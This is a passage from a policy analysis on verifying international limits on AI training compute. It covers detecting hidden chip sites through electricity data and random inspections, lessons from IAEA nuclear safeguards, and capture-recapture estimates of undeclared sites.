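Looking for sudden changes avoids this problem, because a constant error is the same before and after a site switches on. Parshall tried this on recordings from the campus network of the California Institute of Technology. The unexplained load typically fluctuated by about 4 to 5 kilowatts, so a jump of 26 kilowatts stood out. But about once a day, ordinary equipment caused a jump of 19 to 24 kilowatts, so the margin for telling a hidden site from ordinary equipment is small. A site that was already running when monitoring began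 would also go unnoticed until it stopped or restarted. He has not tested the method on a utility's own line, where a thousand or more customer meters may report only every 15 minutes or every hour.

An energy balance also can't find a site that pays for its power, because the site's use appears in both the upstream reading and the customers' readings. Utilities therefore need both methods, one to find customers with unusual patterns of use and one to find power that no customer's meter records.

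More frequent readings could help identify the training itself. As at a declared data center, power rises and falls with each training step, which took 10 to 16 seconds in the three jobs that Parshall used. He added the recorded power use of these jobs to real grid data and tested whether a detector could find it. The detector found a 16-chip site in almost every hour if the site drew power from only one of the line's three wires. If the load was spread evenly over all three, the signal was mostly lost in the background. False alarms are another obstacle to using this method nationally. At one false alarm per line per day, the rate he aimed for, the roughly 200,000 distribution lines in the United States would produce 6 million a month.

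### Sites behind a larger customer's meter

A hidden site could also share the meter of a host, such as a factory or a large office building. Parshall assumes that the extra load would go unnoticed if the host's average load was at least five times the site's. To hide a 16-chip site, a host would have to average about 128 kilowatts. He estimates that 235,000 places in the United States use that much power, but fewer than 1,000 use enough to hide a 2,048-chip site, which draws 3.3 megawatts.

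Electricity data can produce this list of possible hosts but can't show which ones have chips, because other new equipment could raise a factory's consumption by the same amount. Inspectors therefore have to visit some of these sites, and they can choose them at random.

Suppose S of the N possible hosts have a hidden site, and a visit to the right host finds it with probability d. To find at least one site with probability g, inspectors need about

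k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d

visits, without returning to a host they have already checked. The formula works as long as k is no larger than N. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need 131 sites of 16 chips. With 235,000 hosts, a 95 percent target and visits that never miss, k is about 5,300. Parshall allows two years for the search, so this is about 2,650 visits a year. The table gives his results for other cases, with the number of hidden sites in brackets.

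| Size of run (operations) | Visits a year, 16-chip sites | 128-chip sites | 2,048-chip sites | Site size unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 24,112 (13) | 8,239 (2) | 329 (1) | 39,966 |
| 10²⁶ | 2,649 (131) | 1,627 (18) | 329 (1) | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ | 267 (1,313) | 181 (174) | 77 (12) | 804 |

For comparison, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Only one number in the table is higher. A government can therefore organize visits on this scale, but chip inspectors would still need the legal right to enter that workplace inspectors already have.

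The largest runs are the easiest to catch because they need the most sites, and inspectors have to find only one. The method works poorly for small runs. A run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations would need only about two sites of 16 chips, so the formula gives about 91,000 visits a year, three times the number of workplace inspections. Electricity data could therefore support a limit of 10²⁶ operations much better than the draft's limit.

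The table also assumes that utilities notice every site that uses more than a fifth of its host's electricity. Parshall tested a very simple screen that flags any customer whose monthly use rises by at least 20 percent for six months. It missed 17 to 26 percent of the sites it should have caught. Inspectors would therefore have to add the unflagged customers to the pool for random visits, which roughly doubles the number of visits. If a visit to the right building finds the chips only half the time, the number of visits doubles again. Detecting a run of 10²⁶ operations on 16-chip sites would then take about 10,000 visits a year, which is still manageable, but detecting one of 10²⁵ would take more than 90,000.

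The screen also flagged 17 of 804 customers when no hidden site was present. At that rate, the 943,000 buildings above 25 kilowatts would produce about 20,000 false flags, and the table does not count the visits needed to check them. The estimate is rough because most of the 804 meters were on campuses. Parshall expects improved methods to be more accurate, but nobody has measured their error rates.

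With many hosts, more people may also learn about the chips. If one person at each of 131 hosts knows about them, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting them, the earlier whistleblower model gives a 73 percent chance of at least one report. Technicians, electricians and internet providers might also notice something.

### A sampling frame that the chip owner did not write

Utility records give inspectors a second list to sample from. The chip owner decides what goes into the declared inventory, but the utility keeps its own customer list for billing. That list contains places rather than chips, so inspectors can select a building with grid power even if none of the chips inside it were declared.

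Suppose utility records identify 100,000 candidate buildings, and 500 of them contain a covert site. About 600 random visits would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one covert site, because the chance that every visit misses is 0.995^600, or just under 0.05. The calculation is the same as for a sample of declared chips, but here the violator can't reduce the chance of detection by leaving chips off a declaration.

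Visits that find nothing also give inspectors evidence about whether the declared inventory is complete. If 600 visits find nothing, and visits never miss a site, inspectors can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 500 of the candidate buildings contain an undeclared site. At 16 chips per site, this limits the hidden chips in those buildings to about 8,000. A sample of the declared inventory, however large, can't provide such a limit. The limit is loose, though, because if there were 100 undeclared sites with 1,600 chips in total, 600 visits would still find none of them 55 percent of the time.

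The list of buildings from the utility's records can also miss sites. If half of the 500 sites generated their own power and were missing from the list, inspectors would need about 1,200 visits. If all 500 were missing, inspectors would find none of them by visiting buildings on the list.

Even finding a 16-chip site may not prove a violation, because the MIRI draft allows one unless the owner links it with others to form a larger cluster. Rahman cautions that a regulator might not be able to prove that a small site is part of a larger run. Inspectors would still need evidence of that connection from the site's logs, network connections or staff.

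### What utilities have found before

The closest precedent is a campaign against cannabis growers in Canada. *Smart Metering program*, a fact sheet from BC Hydro, British Columbia's main electricity company, states that more than 60 percent of growing operations were stealing power. It credits smart meters with reducing theft by more than 80 percent, against a target of 75 percent. *Letter from Greg Reimer* (2016), by an executive vice president of the company, put the theft at 500 gigawatt-hours a year in 2006 and 850 in a later analysis.

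These sites were similar in size to a small AI site. Parshall uses police records of the growers' lamps to estimate that 850 gigawatt-hours of stolen electricity a year went to 3,000 to 4,800 sites, each with 20 to 32 kilowatts of lighting. Including the electricity used for fans and cooling would raise the estimated size of each site and reduce their number to perhaps 1,200 to 1,700. Before it had smart meters, the company recorded only about 430 to 594 thefts a year, so it missed most of them.

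The 80 percent reduction is only weak evidence that energy balancing works. BC Hydro set up about 9,000 measuring points to balance its lines, but began connecting them to its theft detection system only in October 2014, after theft had been falling for two years. Most of the early decline came from customers' smart meters and from analysis of meter and transformer data. The figures also come from the company itself, and Reimer was replying to an opposition politician who had accused the company of inflating its estimates of theft. Some growers may have closed, moved or started paying, so the company did not necessarily find 80 percent of the sites.

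Growers also appear to have adapted to earlier checks. A law had allowed local governments to obtain lists of homes with high electricity use, and Reimer writes that electricity theft then "increased dramatically from 2006 to 2011." Growers probably bypassed their meters to stay off the lists. Operators of hidden chips might do the same if utilities screened only customers' meters.

Other utilities have looked for smaller loads. By 2023, Sacramento's municipal utility was reporting homes to the police if they used more than 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month, an average of 3.8 kilowatts. A 16-chip site draws about seven times as much. A utility in Washington State had identified 28 unauthorized cryptocurrency mines by March 2018. Between 2020 and 2025, Malaysia's national utility found about 14,500 places where miners were stealing power.

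Parshall's collection of cases also shows how much such searches can miss. Iranian authorities seized 240,000 mining machines over three years, but an official estimated that about 700,000 were still running. In 2013, data analysis supplied only 8 percent of theft leads at five British electricity suppliers, while meter readers supplied 26 percent.

In almost all of these cases, the customer was stealing power or running a business on a household account, so the utility had its own reason to investigate. A utility loses no money on an AI site that pays the commercial rate, so it would probably look for one only if a regulator required it to.

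### Power and records beyond inspectors' reach

Parshall leaves off-grid power for later work. A site that runs entirely on its own generators or solar panels does not appear in the customer list or an energy balance. Inspectors would need other evidence to find it, such as fuel purchases or a tip from someone who works there.

His numbers also apply only to the United States. The count of commercial buildings comes from a 2018 survey, and other countries have a different mix of buildings, industries and meters. A country with more heavy industry for its size would have more places that could host large sites, and a country with few smart meters would have less data to rule buildings out.

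Privacy law can prevent inspectors from using data that utilities already hold. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that a court found Sacramento's program illegal after the utility sent police more than 33,000 tips. The utility's analysts had admitted that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain high electricity use.

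According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented the petitioners, the program violated a state law on the privacy of residents' electricity data. The law has an exception for investigations, but the court held that searching the records of whole zip codes without any report of a crime did not qualify. The court dismissed a separate claim under California's constitution, a decision that EFF disputes.

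The ruling is less of an obstacle to screening businesses than to screening homes. Parshall notes that US law gives commercial customers less protection from searches, and that officials can obtain administrative warrants to inspect businesses. An inspectorate would still need clear legal authority to screen millions of customers whom nobody suspects of anything.

The most serious limit for an international agreement is that a government may control its utilities. Parshall is mainly concerned with private violators and assumes that the meter readings are accurate. A state hiding a site could remove it from the customer list or alter its readings. An altered customer reading would leave a gap in the energy balance unless the state also changed the upstream reading. Inspectors could check for this by putting their own meters on a random selection of lines. But this would not reveal a site that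 draws power through a larger customer's meter, because every reading could be correct.

Foreign inspectors would also need far more visits than current proposals allow. Even if they could use all 20 of the MIRI draft's yearly challenge inspections for random visits, they would make only 40 in two years. If 131 sites with 16 chips each were hidden among 235,000 possible hosts, the inspectors would have about a 2 percent chance of finding one. A government could use electricity data to find private violators on its own territory, but with so few visits, other countries could not rely on random inspections to check whether the government itself was hiding chips.

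## How did nuclear inspectors deal with undeclared sites?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked national inventories of nuclear material for more than 50 years, but for the first 20 it hardly looked for anything undeclared. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. Each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then count and weigh containers, take samples, and compare the results with the operator's accounts. They aim to check material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon.

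These agreements also allow special inspections at undeclared places. But according to Baker, the IAEA has considered them appropriate only when it already had credible evidence of a violation. He collected experts' explanations for this limit, most of which come with little evidence. Negotiators reportedly expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, thought most states could not build a complete nuclear fuel industry alone, and believed governments would never accept wider access.

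### Iraq

Iraq showed in 1991 that these assumptions were wrong. Inspectors had been verifying its declared material while a secret weapons program operated in buildings next to the declared ones. The program came close to producing a weapon, and outsiders learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

The checks on declared material had not failed. After invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to take uranium from an inspected reactor, but it dropped the plan when bombing destroyed equipment it needed. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under a comprehensive agreement, but Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under such agreements. The weak-link argument gives us reason to expect this when inspectors guard only the declared route.

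The ceasefire terms then gave inspectors in Iraq far more access than usual. One of them recalls "dream conditions for verification" in *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, part of a collection of interviews by PNNL, a US government laboratory. Even so, inspectors relied on other governments to tell them where to look. Member states' overhead images led them to an army barracks that held equipment from an undeclared site. Iraq obstructed the visit. In July 1991, after a high-level mission, it declared uranium enrichment work it had hidden.

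### The Additional Protocol

Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's member states confirmed that the agency had to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. The agency could do some of this under existing agreements. It began using satellite images and environmental sampling, in which an inspector wipes a surface with a cloth and a laboratory tests it for particles of nuclear material. Other measures needed new legal authority, so the IAEA wrote the Additional Protocol, which each state has to ratify separately.

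| | Comprehensive agreement alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and most facilities that hold it | Also mines, other buildings on nuclear sites, related research and makers of equipment such as centrifuges |

| Access to other places | Special inspections, in rare cases | The newly declared places, and environmental sampling almost anywhere |
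| What the IAEA can conclude | Declared material stayed in peaceful use | Also that the state has no undeclared material or activities |

A state that cannot give inspectors access to a location only has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in other ways, for example at a neighboring site.

The wider declarations can help even when they are false, because inspectors have more statements to compare. For instance, if nuclear waste contains less plutonium than it should, someone may have taken the rest to a secret plant. The IAEA now combines such evidence to assess each state as a whole. By the end of 2018, it had designed inspection plans on this basis for 130 states, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019). Once it is confident that a state has no undeclared facilities, it inspects the declared ones less often, which offsets some of the extra work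 of looking for undeclared ones.

The IAEA is slow to reach that confidence. For 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements in force. Exemptions are another problem, because states with little or no nuclear material can suspend most of their obligations. The IAEA says it can no longer draw any conclusion about states that still do this under the original terms. An AI agreement that excused small chip owners from reporting could have the same problem.

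### Rebuilding South Africa's inventory

South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 and declared hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete, so inspectors had to work out how much the country had ever produced.

Most of the uncertainty came from one plant. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a product with more of the isotope uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. The amounts should balance:

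uranium-235 in product = uranium-235 in feed − uranium-235 in tails

South Africa had measured the valuable product carefully but paid little attention to the tails. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) gives their weight as 370,643 kilograms and their average uranium-235 content as 0.456 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. That is 263 kilograms of uranium-235, so the usual margin of two standard deviations is 526 kilograms.

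The declared product fell short of the calculated amount. The IAEA did not publish the size of the gap, but South African officials said that the margin of measurement error was more than five times the gap. From this, Cochran inferred a gap of about 88 to 105 kilograms. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) estimates that the country's seven weapon cores contained 385 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or roughly 48 kilograms of uranium-235 each. The gap was therefore enough for about two weapons. Measurement error could easily explain it, but a margin that large could also have hidden enough material for ten weapons.

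Inspectors could not settle the matter with the balance alone, so they examined the plant's history. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) says they compared production figures with records of equipment in operation, transfers and electricity use. The rules required operators to keep records for only five years, but South Africa had kept many from the mid-1970s. According to inspectors' recollections in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, forensic laboratories in several countries dated samples of the records' paper and ink to rule out forgery, and the team recreated 15 years of operations with hand calculators.

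By September 1993, the team had carried out more than 150 inspections at individual sites and examined many thousands of records. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that explanations of particular operating periods and shutdowns had substantially reduced the gap. A separate estimate of how much the plant could have produced was also consistent with the declaration. A discrepancy at a second plant, which made fuel for power reactors, was still unresolved. Inspectors and South African staff later spent years measuring uranium in thousands of waste drums, which raised the declared total slightly.

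Inspectors lacked some records even in this favorable case. South Africa withheld shipping documents to protect the identity of its foreign uranium suppliers, so inspectors could not check its uranium imports against the sellers' papers. It also had no records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into the weapons program, because staff had treated the material as ordinary metal.

In their first report on South Africa, in September 1992, the inspectors said they had found no evidence that its inventory was incomplete. They had visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a metal shed that the air force said it used for storage. Six months later, the president announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. The desert site contained two shafts for testing them. South Africa had melted down the weapons before its safeguards agreement began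 and included their uranium in its declaration. According to a U.S. House of Representatives document, it had no legal duty to disclose the former program. A country could therefore declare all its nuclear material while concealing what the material had been for, and a complete list of chips would likewise not reveal past training runs.

### Tips and special inspections

South Africa let the inspectors into every place they asked to see. Baker reviews how the IAEA came to investigate undeclared facilities in four less cooperative states.

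| State | What led the IAEA to the facilities |
|---|---|
| Iraq | Defeat in war and the inspection powers that followed |
| North Korea | Tips from the United States |
| Iran | Intelligence tips about the first two; Iran disclosed another shortly before Western governments announced it |
| Syria | Intelligence tips about a reactor that Israel had already bombed, and three other sites |

The IAEA's routine processes did not provide the main lead in any of the four cases. They did contribute in North Korea, where early inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Syria's government said it had bought a mineral to shield hospital treatment rooms, but inspectors found this was false by checking the supplier's shipping documents, which listed the mineral for filtering acid. The IAEA never made a special inspection in Syria, and it took several years to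 conclude that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor.

The sample is only four states, and it excludes any facility that was never found. Almost all of the cases come from states without an Additional Protocol in force. Baker knew of no major failure where the protocol was in force, but also of hardly any serious attempt to evade it, so there is little evidence of how well the stronger system would find a secret plant.

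Inspectors relied on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look for undeclared sites, and the agencies relied on inspectors to check those tips. Other governments may doubt an intelligence agency's claims, but an inspector who takes samples at the suspected site can produce evidence that more of them will believe.

### Iran since 2025

In Iran, inspectors confirmed a past violation without finding the material involved. They took environmental samples at suspected sites and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. The IAEA (2025) concluded that nuclear material had been present at three undeclared locations, but it did not know where the material was.

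Inspectors have since lost track of much of the declared material too. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran has not let inspectors return to them. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, and by the end of July 2025 it had told Iran that the check of this material was overdue (IAEA, 2026). By November 2026, inspectors had gone 17 months without access to the bombed sites. They did visit the Bushehr power plant in August 2025. The IAEA (2025) warned that the longer it could not verify the declared inventories, the greater the risk that it could give no assurance about them.

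Satellite images have been a poor substitute for inspections. In February 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026). The agency asked to verify the material inside because the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has never let inspectors see it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material. For inspectors, this declared plant is therefore hardly different from an undeclared one.

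Iran says that talks on resuming inspections cannot proceed while the United States threatens further attacks, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the IAEA's board on November 19. The MIRI draft permits military action as a last resort, but whichever side is to blame here, the dispute shows that bombing a site can end the inspections that would reveal what equipment survived.

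### Which lessons apply to chips

Chips are easier to account for than uranium. They have serial numbers and can be counted one by one, whereas South Africa's largest uncertainty came from poorly measured material in about 600 cylinders. There are also fewer chip factories than uranium mines and processing plants. An inspector reconstructing a past chip inventory would therefore worry less about measurement than about false or missing records, including the records used to calculate the material balance described earlier.

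Searching for hidden chips is harder because they leave no equivalent of the uranium particles that let inspectors prove material had been at the Iranian sites after it was gone. An empty server hall might still have racks and power cables, but these would not prove which chips had been there. Inspectors would need to arrive before the operator could move the chips, or find records of what it had installed. Electricity records may be the closest substitute for such particles. They remain after the equipment is gone, and they helped to reconstruct South Africa's production, but they show only how much power a site used.

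Enriched uranium stays usable indefinitely, so inspectors had to go back to the start of South Africa's nuclear program. Chips wear out and newer models overtake them, so a batch that disappeared years ago makes up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. Inspectors could reasonably trace recent sales first, although old chips can still be used to exceed a fixed limit on operations.

The IAEA's timetable would not always suit chips. A group of 1,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit in 12 days, too quickly for monthly checks to catch. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 H100s would take about four months, which leaves time for monthly checks. Baker points out that nuclear arms control offers no model for verifying what a computer is doing.

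The legal lessons apply better to AI chips. The IAEA could adopt new techniques such as environmental sampling fairly quickly under its existing powers, but the Additional Protocol needed each state's ratification, and many states still have not ratified it. An AI agreement should therefore include the right to search for undeclared chips from the start. Baker also found that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one, so governments may accept only limited inspections at first. In that case, the agreement could let a majority of members expand them later without a new treaty.

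The other lesson from South Africa is the value of old records. Inspectors succeeded there partly because someone had kept papers that the rules allowed them to throw away. Even before governments agree on any inspections, they could require chip makers, owners and electricity companies to keep sales, disposal and power records for the life of the hardware.

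## What may inspectors claim when several incomplete checks agree?

Every check on a chip inventory can miss a hidden cluster, so inspectors would combine several. Suppose that sales records, electricity data and staff interviews would miss a particular cluster with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. If they fail independently, all three miss it with probability

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

Together, the checks then have a 90 percent chance of finding the cluster, while the best single check, the electricity data, has only a 60 percent chance.

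Multiplying the checks' miss rates is a mistake if the checks tend to fail for the same reason. The same government could falsify the sales records, alter the meter readings and coach the staff. In the worst case, the sales records and interviews miss undeclared chips whenever the electricity data do. The probability that all three miss is then 0.4, the same as for the electricity data alone.

Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. The table assumes that a single cause sometimes defeats all three checks at once and that the checks otherwise fail independently. Each check's own miss rate is the same in every row. The last column starts from a 20 percent chance that a hidden cluster exists and ignores false alarms.

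| Chance that one cause defeats all three checks | Chance that all three miss | Chance of a hidden cluster after three clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 16% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 23% | 5.4% |
| 30% | 31% | 7.2% |
| 40% | 40% | 9.1% |

In the 30 percent row, adding a fourth check that the same government could also defeat lowers the chance that every check misses only from 30.8 to 30.2 percent, even if the new check finds half of all clusters. A check that the government can't influence, such as a foreign supplier's records, would lower that chance to 22 percent even if it found only 30 percent of clusters.

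Whistleblower programs and interviews can also fail together, because both depend on the loyalty of the same people. Baker and colleagues include both among the six layers they call "largely independent".

Checks can also fail together without any deception, because a small site is hard to find by almost any method. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities draw less power, employ fewer people and have a lower public profile. Suppose two checks each find 90 percent of large sites and 10 percent of small ones, and a hidden site is equally likely to be large or small. Each check then has a 50 percent chance of finding the site. If their misses were independent, both would miss it 25 percent of the time. They actually both miss it 41 percent of the time, because both usually miss small sites.

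### Estimating what two lists have missed

The earlier estimate of chips missing from both sides of a census used a simple form of capture-recapture, a method for estimating how many members of a population are on none of the available lists. Ecologists first used it to count animals by marking one catch and seeing how many marked animals turned up in the next. Epidemiologists now use it for groups that are hard to survey, such as people who inject drugs.

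Suppose satellite analysts list 200 data centers in a country, utility records list 150, and 120 sites are on both lists. The satellite list therefore includes 80 percent of the utility's sites. If it also includes 80 percent of all sites, there are 250 in total:

total = sites on list A × sites on list B ÷ sites on both = 200 × 150 ÷ 120 = 250

The two lists together contain 230 different sites, so an estimated 20 are on neither.

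*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives four conditions for this calculation. The lists must be independent, analysts must match entries correctly, every member must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and the population must not change in the meantime. Data centers could break all four. For example, if analysts fail to match 10 of the 120 shared sites because the lists use different company names, the estimate rises from 250 to 273.

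Dependence between checks is the most serious problem for inspectors. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) reports that in public health and demography, being on one list often makes a person more likely to be on the other, and the estimate of the total is then too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* gives an example. French hospital doctors code the diagnoses in a national database and are often also responsible for reporting cases to the other sources, so a case they overlook can be missing from both.

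Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, show how to allow for dependence. They measure it with an odds ratio, which here compares the odds that a site on the satellite list is also on the utility list with the same odds for a site that the satellite list lacks. For two lists, the expected number of missing sites is

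missing = odds ratio × (only on A × only on B) ÷ on both

In the example, 80 sites are only on the satellite list and 30 are only on the utility list, so the number of sites missing from both lists is 20 times the odds ratio.

| Odds ratio | Sites on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent lists) | 20 | 250 |
| 2 | 40 | 270 |
| 5 | 100 | 330 |
| 10 | 200 | 430 |

The two lists are identical in every row, so an inspector can't use them to tell which row is correct. Sun and colleagues suggest choosing a plausible range for the odds ratio and reporting the range of totals it implies. An inspector who believes the ratio is between 1 and 5 would report 20 to 100 missing sites, plus a margin for chance.

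Deliberate hiding is a worse problem than ordinary dependence between the lists. If a government keeps 50 additional sites off both lists, the lists still contain 200 and 150 sites, with 120 on both, and the estimate is still 250 when the true total is 300.

A third list lets analysts estimate how pairs of lists depend on each other, but they usually have to assume that no further dependence links all three. A government that removes the same sites from every list violates that assumption. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that if lists are "irreparably dependent", analysts can't determine the size of the population.

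Investigators can also create dependence between lists. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) found that the standard method can be seriously biased when one source refers people directly to another. Suppose 40 of the 120 shared sites are on the utility list only because satellite analysts told the utility about them. Without those referrals, the utility list would have 110 sites and the overlap would be 80, giving an estimated total of 275 sites, with 45 on neither list. Epoch AI's catalog has a similar problem. Its analysts used public documents to choose many of the sites they then examined in satellite images, so the documents and images don't count as two independent lists.

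Sorting sites by size can remove some of the bias. Suppose a country has 100 large and 100 small sites, and each of two lists independently includes 90 percent of the large ones and 10 percent of the small ones. Each list has 100 sites and 82 are on both, so estimating the total from all sites together gives only 122. Separate estimates for large and small sites give the correct total of 200. However, the estimate for small sites would be very uncertain because it depends on a single site that appears on both lists.

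A high capture-recapture estimate is therefore a reason to search further, although mismatched entries or lists that cover different regions can also cause one. A low estimate is weak evidence that a government is hiding nothing.

### Wording the conclusion

Inspectors should report declared and undeclared chips separately, because the evidence for each is so different. A statement about one operator could read:

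> If the operator used at least 1,000 declared chips for a forbidden run, the sample had a 95 percent chance of revealing it. Inspectors can also be 90 percent confident that the operator has fewer than 10,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, assuming that foreign suppliers did not falsify their records and that no unmonitored factory made chips for the operator.

The bound of 10,000 could come from two calculations. Suppose a material balance leaves 2,000 chips unaccounted for, with a typical error of 4,000. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is 2,000 + 1.645 × 4,000, or about 8,600. Inspectors need separate evidence, such as deliveries of memory to packaging plants, to limit the number of chips that nobody recorded. If that limit is 1,400, also at 95 percent confidence, the two limits add up to 10,000.

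Each of the two limits is wrong at most 5 percent of the time, so the chance that either or both are wrong is at most 10 percent. This holds even if the errors are related, so adding the error rates is safer than multiplying the miss rates of checks that may fail for the same reason.

The 90 percent confidence level accounts for measurement errors but not falsified records. If governments think there is a 10 percent chance that the records are false, and the bound is uninformative in that case, they can have only about 81 percent confidence in it. The assumptions therefore belong in the statement itself, not in a technical annex.

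Readers can also easily mistake an upper bound for an accusation, and take "fewer than 10,000" to mean that inspectors suspect 9,000. In this example, the gap in the balance is only half the typical error, so the operator may have no undeclared chips. Publishing the size of the gap alongside the bound would make this clear.

### What 10,000 hidden chips could train

Governments also need to know what a violator could do with the chips that inspectors can't rule out. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but large training runs achieve only part of that speed. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 of them perform in a year

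10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The earlier estimates at Shavit's speed are about 2.5 times higher because they were based on full utilization. The timetable in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is based on nearly the same assumption.

The largest recent runs are too large for such a cluster. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the largest run it knew of at the time. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which draws on figures from The New York Times, gives nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

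Some leading models need much less. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, 2026) also reports that since June Anthropic has recommended regulating large developers' models from 10²⁵ operations, down from the 10²⁶ it had called a starting point. The 10²⁵ threshold would trigger regulation, whereas the international proposals also include outright bans.

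Koopmanschap and Barten found specific compute limits in four of the eight proposals they compared. The MIRI draft sets the lowest threshold for a ban. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would set the ban at 10²⁷ and require licenses for runs starting at 10²⁵.

| Run or limit | Operations | Time on 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a year |
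|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft's ban | 10²⁴ | 3 days | 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues' ban, Anthropic's proposed threshold | 10²⁵ | 29 days | 800 |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | just under 10 months | 8,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 years | 40,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (approximate), bans by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 8 years | 80,000 |

An upper bound of 10,000 undeclared H100s would therefore give inspectors strong assurance about a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ operations, but almost none about a ban at 10²⁵, because a cluster of that size could break the lower limit 12 times a year. The cluster could also train a model with as much computation as most of this year's Claude models, if its owner knew Anthropic's methods.

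Forum users disagreed about what McCandlish's figures mean for treaties. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the user backslashN (2026) called them "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computation. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the implications depend on how much computation the more dangerous abilities need. He noted that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He reasoned that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ and newer methods are three times as efficient, a model of that level still needs 10²⁶. These numbers are guesses, but if they are right, 10,000 hidden H100s could do that much computation in ten months.

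The violator's choice of number format and training time can change the result. Nesov points out that older chips usually run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a violator who trained in 8-bit format could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The violator could also train for more than a year. Epoch AI has estimated how long a training run can last before the developer would do better to wait for improved algorithms and hardware. But the owner of a hidden cluster has less reason to wait for hardware, because it can't easily buy new chips.

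### How a fixed bound ages

As algorithms improve, the same hidden chips can produce a more capable model. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and thinks it could speed up as AI does more of the research. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation to reach a given capability. After one year, 10,000 H100s running for a year could train a model that would take 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations to train today. After two years, they could train one that would take 1.1 × 10²⁷, more than GPT-6 Astra reportedly used. To give the same assurance, inspectors would have to lower their bound on hidden chips from 10,000 to about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two.

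Small clusters may benefit less from algorithmic improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little for small runs. In his invented example, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. A cluster of 10,000 H100s is large enough to get most of such a gain. The owner of hidden chips also has to learn about the new methods, so an agreement that requires developers to publish them would make those chips more useful.

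The world's growing stock of newer chips partly offsets this. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued for two years, 10,000 H100s would fall from 0.05 percent of the world's capacity to less than 0.005 percent. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so growth may be slowing.

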